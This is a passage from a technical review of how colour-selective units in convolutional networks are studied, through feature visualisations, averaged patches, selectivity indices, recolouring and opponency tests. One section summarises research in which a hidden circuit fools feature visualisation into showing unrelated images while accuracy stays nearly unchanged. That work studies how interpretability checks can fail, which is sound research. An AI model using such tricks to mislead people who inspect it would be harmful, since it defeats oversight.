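
Changing how the image is coded should alter a false ring more than a true one. Researchers can run the search on raw pixels, on waves, and on a small network that turns each pixel's coordinates into a colour, which *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes. A ring that appears under every coding is more likely to come from the unit, although all the codings share the same limits on pixel values.

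The same article describes a check that uses transparency. Ordinary images optimised for a single position don't show which areas strongly affect the unit and which hardly matter. So the algorithm optimises the opacity of each pixel as well as its colour, places a new random background behind the image at every step, and multiplies the objective by the average transparency. Areas that contribute little should then become transparent. Applied to a disc and ring, this would test how much the ring matters to the unit, not just its colour. A weak but real surround might still vanish, because making it transparent increases the objective more than keeping it.

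A diversity term makes the algorithm generate several pictures at once and rewards differences between them. *Feature Visualization* uses it on a unit whose single picture suggested the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, and the set suggested fur texture instead. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. If a colour unit's varied pictures all excite it strongly but only some have a ring, the unit can respond strongly without one. The term can also introduce irrelevant details, so an odd surround in one picture is weak evidence.

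The answer may also depend on the network. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) reports units in VGG-19 that respond to a repeating texture wherever its stripes fall. This tolerance was far less common in ResNet-50, which has connections that skip layers, although both networks were trained on the same task.

Another check is to measure the unit's effective receptive field, the part of its receptive field that noticeably affects its response. Researchers can average the size of each pixel's gradient over many photographs, or change small patches and record the unit's response. If the ring lies outside this area, the unit cannot be comparing it with the disc. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* applies this reasoning to stray patterns in its pictures, which it describes as ["likely outside the neuron's effective receptive field"].

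The most direct test is to replace the ring with grey of the same brightness and feed the picture back to the unit. Three invented units with 3-by-3 windows illustrate what this can reveal. They score pixels for greenness as the earlier examples did for redness, so magenta counts as −1. The balanced unit weights the centre 8 and each neighbour −1, like the earlier centre-surround unit. The lopsided unit uses 15.2 and −0.1, and the centre-only unit uses 16 and 0.

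| Image in the window | Balanced | Lopsided | Centre-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green centre, magenta around it | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Green centre, grey around it | 8 | 15.2 | 16 |
| Green everywhere | 0 | 14.4 | 16 |
| Magenta centre, green around it | −16 | −16 | −16 |

The balanced and lopsided units have the same best and worst images and the same highest and lowest responses, so no feature visualisation, however perfect, could distinguish them. Replacing the ring with grey halves the balanced unit's response but barely affects the lopsided unit's, so only the balanced unit makes a comparison that matters much in practice.

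### How well people can use the pictures

Several studies tested whether synthetic images help people predict a unit's behaviour. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activate a unit of InceptionV1. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. In the main comparison, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

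A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Articles often print just one picture per unit, so these lower figures may be closer to how accurately readers interpret them. Experts did no better than lay people, and accuracy was similar for units that looked easy to interpret and randomly chosen ones.

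Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's responses made the test easier. The test also favoured photographs in one respect, because people used example photographs to make predictions about other photographs. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that explanations mainly concern how units respond to natural inputs.

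*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a harder task that came closer to testing what causes a unit to activate. In an online study, 323 participants compared two versions of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with part covered by a square 90 pixels wide. In one version, the square hid the area whose loss reduced the response most, and in the other, the area whose loss reduced it least. Participants had to pick the version that activated the unit more.

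Participants who saw synthetic images were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no examples. Photographs, blurred photographs and mixtures of the two kinds gave 66% to 67%, so synthetic images helped, but not noticeably more than photographs did. Simple rules, such as choosing the version that left the main object visible, reached about 63% without any knowledge of the unit.

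Results varied greatly between units. One of the easier units appeared to prefer yellow with black, which people could recognise in both the examples and the test images. But a 90-pixel square can cover both a small disc and its ring, so success on this task would not show that people had understood a centre-surround comparison. Replacing only the ring with grey is a finer intervention of the same kind.

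### Can the pictures mislead altogether?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the reliability of feature visualisation through sabotage, measurement and proof. For the sabotage, they added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguished photographs from the images that arise during visualisation. A unit responded to photographs as before, but during visualisation the circuit switched to another signal, so the picture showed something unrelated, such as the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

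They also altered a layer of ResNet-50 without using such a detector. They added units that stayed inactive on photographs but responded at the much higher activation levels that visualisation reaches. All 512 units in the layer then yielded nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change. Ordinary training is not expected to plant a chosen picture such as the *Mona Lisa*, but the experiment matters for colour units because visualisation also drives units in ordinary networks well beyond their normal working range.

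Geirhos and colleagues made the measurement on an unmodified InceptionV1. They generated pictures for the final units, each of which stands for a known category, and compared the activity these caused in every layer with the activity caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 was the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the generated pictures scored close to 0.

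Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is less secure for early colour units, because the test used pictures made for the last layer. A picture of a cat can excite the cat unit even if its colours and textures are unnatural, but those details reveal little about how accurately the method would portray an early unit that responds directly to colour. The result is still a reason to distrust incidental colours in pictures of deep units.

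Geirhos and colleagues assume that the pictures are perfect, so a researcher knows a unit's best and worst images and its response to each. Guessing a response halfway between the extremes for every other image can never be wrong by more than half the range. They prove that, for neural networks in general, no other way of reading the pictures can guarantee a smaller worst-case error, because some other function will always have the same extremes and behave differently in between. The same limit holds even for units that compute a simple weighted sum of several inputs, as the balanced and lopsided units illustrate.

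The proof concerns whether the pictures are guaranteed to be right, and does not imply that they are usually wrong. Extra knowledge about the unit can also rule out the alternatives. For the weighted sums above, knowing the weights would be enough to do this.

### The case for keeping them

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* makes the strongest claim for the method. It argues that the search starts from noise, so every pixel that changes does so because the change made the unit respond more strongly. The picture would therefore show what causes the response, whereas a photograph may only show something that accompanies the cause. This argument is nearly right for raw pixels, but it fails when the picture is coded so that one number affects all of it. In the eight-pixel example, the search changes colours that have no influence on the unit.

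The argument about photographs is stronger. Suppose nearly all the orange spots in a training set are fruit among green leaves. Photographs would not show whether an orange-spot unit also needs the green, whereas an optimised image could contain orange without green. The prediction studies do not refute this advantage of optimised images, because they measured how well people predict responses to photographs, where the two colours would still occur together.

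The method's developers concede in *Feature Visualization* that synthetic images will never give a fully satisfactory understanding on their own, and in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* they support such images with photographs, drawn stimuli and weights. Geirhos and colleagues consider the images useful for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them, and recommend always using them alongside other evidence, such as photographs from the dataset. On that view, a synthetic image of a green disc in a magenta ring is a good reason to test whether a unit compares the two colours. It is weaker evidence that the unit does so on ordinary images, and even weaker evidence that it prefers a disc to a square.

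## Evidence from natural images

Synthetic images can contain patterns that never appear in photographs, so researchers also look at which parts of photographs excite a unit. They run the network over a large collection, record the unit's response at every position, and cut out the patches that produced the strongest responses, each the size of the unit's receptive field. If a unit's strongest patches all show red spots on a bluish background, the spots come from the photographs and not from the image coding or smoothness penalty used to make synthetic images.

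One reason to use natural images was distrust of synthetic ones. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk left out visualisation methods because the pictures these produced matched the colours that actually triggered the units "only spuriously". They gave no figures for this.

### Averaging the strongest patches

A hundred patches are hard to summarise by eye. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, therefore averaged them into one image, which they call the Neuron Feature. Their network was VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit they kept at most 100 patches, all with at least 70% of the unit's highest response, and computed

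$$NF = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}\, I_j$$

where $I_j$ is a patch, $a_j$ is the unit's response to it, $a_{\max}$ is the unit's highest response to any image and $N$ is the number of patches. A patch that drives the unit at 80% of its maximum therefore counts 0.8 times as much as the best one.

The Neuron Feature is sharp if the patches look alike and blurred if they don't. In VGG-M's first layer, where patches are only 7 pixels wide, it typically shows an edge, often coloured. In the second layer it shows textures, bars, curves and blobs, and in deeper layers it shows flowers, cars and dog faces.

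Averaging can itself produce a false disc. Suppose a unit responds to red squares at any angle, and its strongest patches contain centred squares 20 pixels wide, each turned by a random amount. Every patch is red within 10 pixels of the centre, and none is red beyond about 14 pixels, where the corners end. Between those distances, the red in the average fades equally in all directions and reaches half strength at 10.8 pixels. The Neuron Feature is then a disc with a soft edge, although no patch contains a disc. Looking at the individual patches would reveal the squares, and Rafegas and colleagues print example patches beside their averages.

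### The colour selectivity index

Rafegas and colleagues also wanted a number for how much a unit's preferred patches have to do with colour. They treat each pixel of the Neuron Feature as a point in a three-dimensional colour space, in which one axis, the intensity axis, runs from black through grey to white. They then find the direction in which the points spread out most (the first principal component) and measure its angle from the intensity axis:

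$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is the intensity axis and $\mathbf{v}$ is the principal component, which is calculated with more weight on pixels where the patches agree. A Neuron Feature that varies only between light and dark scores 0, and one that varies only in colour scores 1.

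For an invented unit whose Neuron Feature is a flat red disc on flat cyan, the points lie at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so $\mathbf{v}$ is (1, −1, −1). If the colour space is a simple rotation of red, green and blue, $\mathbf{b}$ is (1, 1, 1) and the cosine is −1/3. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so only the cosine's absolute value matters, and the angle is 70.5°. The index is 70.5/90, or 0.78.

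An orange disc, (1, 0.5, 0), on its opposite hue, (0, 0.5, 1), would score exactly 1. The red-cyan unit scores less because cyan has two channels on and red has only one, so part of the contrast is between dark and light. More importantly for the circular detector, the index depends on which colours the Neuron Feature contains, not on where they are. A red square on cyan, or red on the left and cyan on the right, would also score 0.78.

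Another version of the index works with responses instead of picture colours. In the form given by *Planckian Jitter* (2022), which concerns networks trained without labels, it is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\sum_j w'_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the unit's response to patch $j$ in colour and $w'_j$ its response to the same patch in greyscale. If three patches produce responses of 10, 8 and 6 in colour and 4, 3 and 2 in greyscale, the index is $1 - 9/24$, or about 0.63. *Planckian Jitter* counts a unit as highly colour-selective above 0.25 and as practically colour-blind below 0.1.

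The two versions can give very different scores. For example, a unit that responds to the dimpled skin of lemons and ignores colour can score high on the first version, because its strongest patches are yellow. It scores 0 on the second, because a grey lemon excites it just as much. The second, greyscale version is therefore better evidence that a unit depends on colour, since it changes the colour and leaves the pattern of light and dark alone. But it is no more informative about layout than the first. The three invented units introduced at the beginning (hue-selective, colour-contrast and colour centre-surround) don't respond to any grey image, so all three have an index of 1.

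With the first version, Rafegas and colleagues found that 40% of the units in VGG-M's first layer were colour-selective, as were 30% in the second and around 20% in each deeper layer. Because the layers grow from 96 units to 512, the number of colour-selective units still rises, from about 38 in the first layer to about 100 in each of the last three. Two related networks, VGG-F and VGG-S, gave similar results. Rafegas and Vanrell had already reported in *Color spaces emerging from deep convolutional networks* (2016) that selectivity declines with depth.

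VGG-M as a whole was less accurate without colour. On a subset of ImageNet, its top label was wrong for 27.5% of colour images and 51.1% of the same images in greyscale. Some of this increase may simply be due to the unfamiliarity of greyscale images, because the network was trained on colour photographs.

### Two favourite hues and the question of inhibition

Many colour units respond most strongly to more than one hue. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, describe units in early layers that respond to opponent colour edges, units beyond the first layer that respond to single hues spread widely round the hue circle, and units in deeper layers that respond to combinations of colour and shape. Rafegas and Vanrell (2018) also found units that respond to two groups of stimuli whose hues are roughly opposite.

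Harris and colleagues object to calling such units opponent, because that would require knowing what inhibits them as well as what excites them. When they wrote, they knew of no demonstration that any learned unit in a convolutional network was truly opponent.

Two more invented units show why the objection matters. Both prefer red on the left and cyan on the right. The adding unit gains 1 for red on the left and 1 for cyan on the right, and nothing lowers its response. The subtracting unit takes the redness of its left half, from −1 for cyan to 1 for red, and subtracts the redness of its right half. Their pre-activations are:

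| Image in the window | Adding unit | Subtracting unit |
|---|---|---|
| Red left, cyan right | 2 | 2 |
| Red everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Cyan everywhere | 1 | 0 |
| Grey everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Cyan left, red right | 0 | −2 |

Each unit's strongest patches would show red beside cyan, and both units have a greyscale index of 1, but only the subtracting unit compares the two sides. Patches from further down the ranking would help distinguish the units, because plain red excites the adding unit at half strength and does not activate the subtracting unit. The lowest-ranked patches would not help, because the ReLU turns both entries in the last row into 0. Harris and colleagues developed a formal test of opponency with artificial stimuli.

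Despite this objection, a high greyscale index still shows that a unit's response to real photographs depends on their colour, and the patches show which colours accompany its strongest responses. This is enough to call it a colour unit, but not to call it opponent or to say that it compares a centre with a surround.

### Recolouring the preferred patch

In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) went further by editing the patches. For each unit in the classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, they searched the 1.2 million ImageNet training photographs for the patch that excited it most. The rest of the procedure had three steps.

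1. They divided each patch into segments with k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups items by how close they are to a group's average. The items here were pixels and the measure was their colour, so a berry and the leaves around it would usually end up in different segments.
2. They changed the colour of one segment at a time, varying its hue and its chroma (the strength of the colour), while the pattern of light and dark across the patch stayed as it was.
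3. They recorded the unit's response to each version.

Recolouring part of a photograph, like replacing a ring with grey in a synthetic image, can directly test whether a unit compares a central colour with the colour around it. If a unit responds most strongly to a patch showing a red berry on green leaves, and the response falls when only the leaves change colour, then the response depends on the colour of the surround. The test cannot show whether the unit also needs a circular shape, because the berry keeps its outline in every version.

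Flachot's doctoral thesis, *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), reports the results more fully. In the first layers of the VGG networks, most colour units were single-opponent, defined in this study as selective for one hue across the whole receptive field. Double-opponent units, which are selective for different hues in different segments, were common in AlexNet's first layer and in the fourth layer of the VGG networks. Flachot suggests that receptive-field size is the deciding factor, since double-opponent units appear once the field is about 10 pixels wide. Smaller fields may leave too little room for two colours side by side. In deeper layers hue selectivity became more varied, and some units were selective for up to three hues, each in its own segment.

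Some units also favoured two hues within the same segment, the second usually about 180° from the first. Such a unit responds, for example, to both orange and blue in that part of the image, so the concern of Harris and colleagues matters in practice.

Another result partly answers their objection. Units tended to respond less to a segment in a non-preferred hue than to the same segment in grey. With grey as the baseline, this suggests that non-preferred hues inhibit the units. The result is a tendency across units, measured on patches chosen for their extreme responses, so it doesn't show what proportion of units are opponent.

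Early units in each network also preferred a wide range of hues, while the preferences of late units fell mainly along one line, from blue to orange. Flachot points out that cells in the macaque's visual system show almost the reverse, preferring a narrow range of hues in the relay between eye and cortex and a wide range in the cortex.

The photographs are a likely reason for the preference. *The "super-importance of hue" in psychophysics, physiology, and AI* reports that the colours of objects in several image collections lie overwhelmingly in the orange region, and Rafegas and colleagues noticed that the colours VGG-M's units prefer coincide with colour biases in ImageNet. Rafegas and Vanrell give blue sky around an object as an example of what deep units prefer. A network that sees many warm-coloured objects against the sky could easily learn an orange centre with a blue surround.

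Flachot and Gegenfurtner also tested whether the networks still recognised the objects in the recoloured images. Accuracy was highest for the colours to which the units responded most. It was lowest when the hue was about 90° from the original, lower even than for greyscale images. Surprisingly, a 90° shift reduced accuracy more than a 180° shift. Part of the explanation may be that some units respond to both a hue and its opposite in the same place, so they would stay active after a 180° shift.

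After a colour change, networks were also more likely to mislabel images that had excited colour-sensitive units than other images. This gives some support to the claim that networks use these units, but does not prove it. The recolouring changed the input to every unit, so the errors may not come from the colour units. The networks had also trained on these photographs in their original colours. And images that excite colour units probably contain many objects, such as lemons, whose colour helps to identify them, so recolouring would disrupt any part of the network that relies on colour.

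### Does colour sensitivity fall with depth?

Flachot and Gegenfurtner found high colour sensitivity in the last convolutional layer of all three networks, which was the fifth, thirteenth or sixteenth depending on the network. Engilberge and colleagues had concluded from VGG-19 and AlexNet that deeper units are less sensitive to colour. Both studies used these two networks, so the disagreement must come from the images and the definition of sensitivity.

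Engilberge and colleagues ran VGG-19 on photographs in colour and in greyscale. For each unit they averaged the response over all positions and all images, and subtracted the greyscale average from the colour average:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a'_i$$

where $a_i$ is the response to image $i$ in colour and $a'_i$ the response in greyscale. A unit counted as colour-sensitive if $S$ was more than two standard deviations from zero, with the standard deviation taken across the units of its layer. About 7.1% of units qualified, with little variation between layers, while the average sensitivity declined with depth.

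Averaging over all images gives low scores to units with rare preferences, which are common in deep layers. Suppose an early unit responds at 1.5 to every colour image and at 1 to every greyscale one. A deep unit responds only to red berries, which appear in one image out of a hundred, with a response of 10 in colour and 2 in greyscale. Then $S$ is 0.5 for the early unit and $8/100 = 0.08$ for the deep one. The greyscale index, calculated on each unit's strongest images, ranks them in the opposite order, with $1 - 1/1.5 = 0.33$ for the early unit and $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$ for the deep one.

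The average $S$ can miss opponent units, which compare colours. For example, a unit that outputs 1 for grey, 2 for red and 0 for cyan has an $S$ of 0 if red and cyan are equally frequent, because the increase for red cancels the decrease for cyan.

The threshold also largely determines how many units qualify. When a layer's differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 5% of them lie beyond two standard deviations, however large the differences are. For any distribution with an average of zero, that share cannot exceed a quarter. Engilberge and colleagues therefore could not have found a layer with 40% colour units, and a share that stays near 7% is not good evidence that colour matters equally throughout the network.

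| Study | What it measures | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Rafegas and colleagues | Spread of colours in the average of the strongest patches | Share of colour units falls from 40% to about 20% |
| Engilberge and colleagues | Average response to all colour images minus average response to greyscale versions | Average sensitivity falls, share stays near 7% |
| Flachot and Gegenfurtner | Effect of recolouring segments of each unit's strongest patch | High sensitivity in the last convolutional layer |

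Flachot adds that the choice of photographs may explain the low share. Engilberge and colleagues used a few broad categories, such as planes and sheep, that are hard to identify by colour, whereas ImageNet as a whole includes lemons, bananas and many birds that differ in plumage. Flachot also criticises Rafegas and Vanrell's use of averaging, because it can blur complicated patterns in deep layers and a bias in the photographs can be mistaken for a unit's preference.

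These results are compatible. The average effect of removing colour from an arbitrary photograph may well shrink with depth, while colour-sensitive units depend strongly on colour when an object they respond to appears. The last result is the most relevant to single units because it concerns stimuli to which each unit responds.

Engilberge and colleagues also showed their colour-sensitive units 100 images of one flat colour each, covering the hue circle. Most of the tuning curves had one or two peaks. One unit responded to nearly every hue except a particular one. Some units did not respond at all, and the researchers suggest this was because the images had no shapes or texture. This lack of response does not distinguish a colour centre-surround unit from an object detector, such as one for buses, because neither would respond to a flat colour.

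### Newer networks

*Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks* (Bianco, 2025) applied a version of the greyscale index to vision transformers, a more recent design that divides an image into patches and passes information between all of them. The comparison included ordinary vision transformers, the DINOv2 family (vision transformers trained without labels) and ResNet-18, a convolutional network. The images were handwritten digits, each randomly assigned one of ten colours, so a digit's colour was unrelated to its shape.

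Bianco counted a feature as colour-selective only if its response to greyscale images was less than a quarter of its response to colour images, a much stricter cut-off than the one in *Planckian Jitter*. By this standard, 1.4% of ResNet-18's features were colour-selective, compared with 9% to 12% for DINOv2 and 16% to 37% for the other transformers. Many of the transformers' colour-selective features favoured two ranges of hue. In all but the smallest DINOv2 model, the peaks of the two ranges were more than 135° apart on average.

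Preferences for two distant hues therefore also occur outside the convolutional networks of the 2010s. But Bianco describes the pattern as a high degree of "color opponency" based on the hues that excite a feature, so the objection of Harris and colleagues applies here too. The study also provides no evidence about centre and surround, because each feature summarises a whole image rather than one position in it, and the digits had no coloured surround.

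A low share of colour-selective features can understate how much colour information a network carries. ResNet-18 had only seven such features out of 512, yet a simple classifier that used all its features named the colours of vehicles correctly 54.6% of the time, ahead of every unmodified DINOv2 model (41.6% to 51.8%). Almost two thirds of ResNet-18's features were weakly selective, and together they evidently carried a lot of information about colour.

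### Berries, ladybirds and traffic lights

No index can separate colour, shape and object when they vary together in the photographs. If the patches that activate a unit most strongly show red discs, the discs may be berries, ladybirds or traffic lights, and the unit might be responding to red, roundness, a glossy highlight or the object as a whole.

This is a practical problem in deep layers. Rafegas and colleagues devised a second index for how far a unit's strongest patches come from a few categories:

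$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $M$ the number of categories among them. It is 1 if all the patches belong to one category and 0 if each belongs to a different one. In the fifth layer of VGG-M, more than half the units scored above 0.6, which for 100 patches means fewer than about 40 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. One unit in that layer was highly selective for ladybirds, and a unit in the fourth layer preferred red mushrooms. On the evidence of a few patches, either could pass for a detector of red discs. Engilberge and colleagues found a comparable unit in VGG-19 whose strongest images were all of yellow buses.

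Early layers showed no such preference for categories, so object category is less of a concern there, but shape and colour can still be correlated in the images. Suppose a collection has 1,000 red spots of the right size for some unit, 950 round and 50 square, and the unit responds equally well to both shapes. About 95 of its 100 strongest patches will be round, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for discs unless that share is compared with the 95% of red spots in the collection that are round.

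Even if discs exceeded that proportion, the result would be ambiguous, because round red things may differ from square ones in other ways. Berries are often shiny, for example, and traffic lights glow against a dark housing. Recolouring a berry separates its colour from its other properties, but its outline remains tied to its being a berry. Separating outline from object identity requires stimuli in which the experimenter sets shape and colour independently.

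## Evidence from controlled stimuli

Physiologists study visual neurons by showing an animal simple images, such as stripes, spots and plain colours, and changing one property at a time. In a 2020 preprint, later published in *Neural Computation*, Harris and colleagues applied this method to network units and turned it into an automatic test of whether a unit is opponent.

### The baseline test

The test requires a set of images that differ in a chosen respect, the unit's response to each image, and a baseline. Harris and colleagues use the response to a black image, in which every pixel value is zero. If $r(s)$ is the response to image $s$ and $r_0$ is the baseline, the unit is opponent for that set of images, excited by some and inhibited by others, when

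$$\min_s r(s) < r_0 < \max_s r(s)$$

A unit that responds but never crosses the baseline is non-opponent, and a unit that no image excites or inhibits is unresponsive.

The spatial test uses greyscale gratings, which are stripes that vary smoothly between black and white. The gratings differ in angle, stripe width and position. The colour test uses uniform fields of colour, one for each whole degree of hue. A unit that passes both tests counts as double-opponent.

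Gratings can help to identify a centre-surround unit even though they contain no discs. Such a unit is selective for the width and position of the stripes and responds at a broad range of angles, whereas an edge unit responds mainly near one angle. A flat orientation curve would not show that a unit is selective for discs, however, because a unit with a square centre could also give a fairly flat curve.

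Both tests have a precise meaning for a unit that computes a weighted sum of pixel values. A grating is a uniform mid-grey plus a wave that varies equally above and below it. Let $U$ be the change in pre-activation from black to uniform mid-grey, and let $M$ be the largest change that any of the waves can add. Shifting a wave by half a cycle reverses its effect, so responses range from $U - M$ to $U + M$ relative to the baseline response to black. They cross the baseline only if $M > |U|$. A spatially opponent unit is therefore one that some wave affects more than uniform mid-grey does.

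In the colour test, only the total weight on each colour channel matters, because every pixel has the same colour. A uniform field changes the pre-activation by

$$W_R R + W_G G + W_B B$$

where each $W$ is the sum of a channel's weights over the whole window. The unit is colour-opponent exactly when at least one total is positive and at least one is negative. With totals of 2 for red, −1 for green and 0 for blue, a red field raises the pre-activation by 2 and a green field lowers it by 1. If all three totals are positive, every hue excites the unit more than black does.

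### A centre-surround picture that failed the test

Harris and colleagues applied the tests to Retina-Net, a small network that Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues designed in 2019 as a rough model of the visual system. Two convolutional layers represent the retina, zero to four "ventral" layers represent the visual cortex, and two final layers classify the image. Every convolutional layer has 32 units except the second, which has 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. A narrow second layer acts as a bottleneck, because all the image information that reaches later layers must pass through its few units.

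Lindsey and colleagues had trained the network on greyscale images and found that a bottleneck led to centre-surround receptive fields in the early layers. Harris and colleagues trained a colour version on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten categories. They trained 300 networks, ten for each of the 30 combinations of bottleneck width and ventral depth. The filters are 9 by 9 pixels, so if they move one pixel at a time, a unit in the second layer draws on a region of 17 by 17 pixels, about half the width of the image.

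To illustrate the method, Harris and colleagues examined all four second-layer units of a network with two ventral layers. They first made a picture of each unit by calculating the gradient of its output for a nearly black image and rescaling the result to make it visible. They set every value in the image to 0.01 so that the ReLUs would not block the signal.

Three of the pictures looked like greyscale edge filters. The remaining picture, for cell 2, looked like a coloured centre with a contrasting surround, either red and blue or magenta and cyan. Based on its picture alone, cell 2 would be a good candidate for a circular colour detector.

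With controlled stimuli, however, cell 2 responded above its baseline to every grating, whatever the angle, stripe width or position. It also responded above baseline to every uniform hue, most strongly at about 240° (blue). Harris and colleagues therefore classed it as non-opponent in both space and colour, and suggest that "tuned to blue" may describe it better than "centre-surround". The three units that looked like greyscale edge filters were double-opponent, although their pictures had shown no sign of colour opponency.

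Harris and colleagues attribute the ambiguity of such pictures to noise, and note that one of the apparent edge filters could also be a dark centre with a magenta surround. The rescaling may add to the ambiguity. If a unit's blue weights are 1 in the centre and 0.2 in the surround, and the rescaling sends the smallest weight to 0 and the largest to 1, the surround appears to contain no blue, although blue light there excites the unit. The gradient also describes small changes near black, whereas the gratings and hues change many pixels by large amounts and can switch first-layer ReLUs on or off.

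The tests leave open whether cell 2 responds to the relation between centre and surround, because neither set of images put one colour inside another. Such a response could go undetected in both tests, as it would in a hypothetical unit whose total weights on red, green and blue are (1, 1, 4) in the centre and (1, 1, −1) in the surround. Every uniform hue raises this unit's pre-activation by at least 2, and every grating raises it too, because the three weights at each position have a positive sum. Harris and colleagues' rule would therefore class the unit as non-opponent in both colour and space. But a blue disc gives 6 in a yellow ring and only 3 in a blue ring, so the unit responds to the contrast between centre and surround. The tests remove the support that cell 2's picture seemed to give to a centre-surround reading, but only a test with a disc in rings of different colours could rule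 that reading out.

### How a narrow layer changes the units

The main results are for whole layers. With a narrow bottleneck, the vast majority of units in the second retinal layer were spatially opponent, and the share of colour-opponent units approached 100% when the layer had a single unit. Most units in the first ventral layer were non-opponent. With wider bottlenecks, the layers became more alike, and up to half of their units were non-opponent for hue. Most colour-opponent units were also spatially opponent, so the share of double-opponent units followed much the same pattern.

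Harris and colleagues suggest that the first ventral layer preserves the opponent code from the bottleneck and adds filters tuned to particular hues. Opponency then returns in the second ventral layer, but they warn that units this deep respond in highly nonlinear ways and may have little in common with opponent units closer to the input.

The number of ventral layers also affects where opponent units appear. Opponency fell in the last convolutional layer and rose in the one before it, whatever the depth of the network. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2019) reported in an earlier workshop paper, *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks*, that each added layer shifted the whole pattern along by one. They concluded that a layer's distance from the output matters more than its distance from the input. A unit's type therefore depends partly on the design of the network,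 so a count from one network may not apply to another. It also depends on training, since untrained networks with random weights never contained opponent units.

To find out which colours oppose each other, Harris and colleagues recorded the hue that most excites each unit and the hue that most inhibits it. Counting the two separately would not show which hues are paired, so they grouped second-layer units by the hue that inhibits them and looked at what excites each group. The main pairing was green with magenta. Narrow bottlenecks favoured a simple code built on extreme red, green and blue values. Wide bottlenecks also produced units that respond most to orange-red or to a hue between cyan and blue, especially in shallow networks.

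Another measurement tracked how quickly the second layer's summed response changes with hue. If a response depends on hue in a simple way, the curve of this rate consists of nearly straight lines. The curves were close to straight in deep networks with narrow bottlenecks and strongly bent in shallow networks with wide ones. A narrow bottleneck therefore seems to favour units that add and subtract colour channels, and uniform fields describe the behaviour of these units best.

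None of these counts measures the number of disc detectors. Three of the four units in the worked example were double-opponent, and all three looked like edge filters.

It is also unclear whether the network benefits from its opponent units. The most accurate colour networks had two units in the bottleneck and four ventral layers, which Harris and colleagues regard as mild support for the idea that opponency helps. *Human Processes in Artificial Vision* (Harris, 2022) later tested resistance to adversarial attacks, which alter images to make a network misclassify them. A higher percentage of opponent units did not consistently improve resistance.

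### What uniform colours miss

A strictly double-opponent unit responds to colour patterns but not to uniform colour. The colour test uses only uniform colours, so it should miss such units. The following example is derived from the definitions, not from a published experiment.

It uses scaled-down versions of the earlier balanced and centre-only units. The balanced unit subtracts the average greenness of the surround from that of a central disc, while the centre-only unit ignores the surround. Greenness is again 1 for green, −1 for magenta and 0 for every grey, including black.

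| Image | Balanced centre-surround unit | Centre-only unit |
|---|---|---|
| Black (the baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| Green everywhere | 0 | 1 |
| Magenta everywhere | 0 | −1 |
| Any grey grating | 0 | 0 |
| Green disc on grey | 1 | 1 |
| Green disc on magenta | 2 | 1 |
| Magenta disc on green | −2 | −1 |

The colour test classifies the centre-only unit as opponent and the balanced unit as unresponsive, although only the balanced unit compares colours in different places. The spatial test does not correct this, because its grey stripes have no greenness and so both units stay at 0. The balanced unit would therefore count as unresponsive on both tests.

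Training would rarely produce a perfect balance. If the centre's weight were 1.01 instead of 1, uniform green would give 0.01 and uniform magenta −0.01, and the unit would count as colour-opponent. That classification would be correct, but it would depend on a 1% imbalance and would not reflect the much larger response to a green disc on magenta.

The rule can also wrongly classify a unit as double-opponent. For example, a unit could add up redness over its whole window, then add the brightness of the left half and subtract the brightness of the right. Uniform red would excite it, uniform cyan would inhibit it, and grey gratings would do either, depending on their position. The unit would pass both tests, but it would prefer red to cyan in every part of its window, so it would lack the opposite colour preferences that the physiologists' definition requires.

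Discs with variable surrounds would fix both problems. The disc stays green while the surround changes from green through grey to magenta. The balanced unit's response rises from 0 to 1 to 2, while the centre-only unit stays at 1. The increase from grey to magenta is especially informative because, if any stimulation of the surround suppressed the unit, as Lennie and Movshon suggest may happen in cortical cells, its response would fall.

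Conway (2001), in *Spatial Structure of Cone Inputs to Color Cells*, set a precedent in physiology by flashing spots of light in and around the receptive fields of cells in monkeys. Each spot stimulated mainly one type of cone, so the influence of each cone type could be mapped at each position instead of inferred from plain colours. Gratings could also test sensitivity to colour contrast if green and magenta stripes replaced the black and white ones.

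### Baseline, tolerance and lightness

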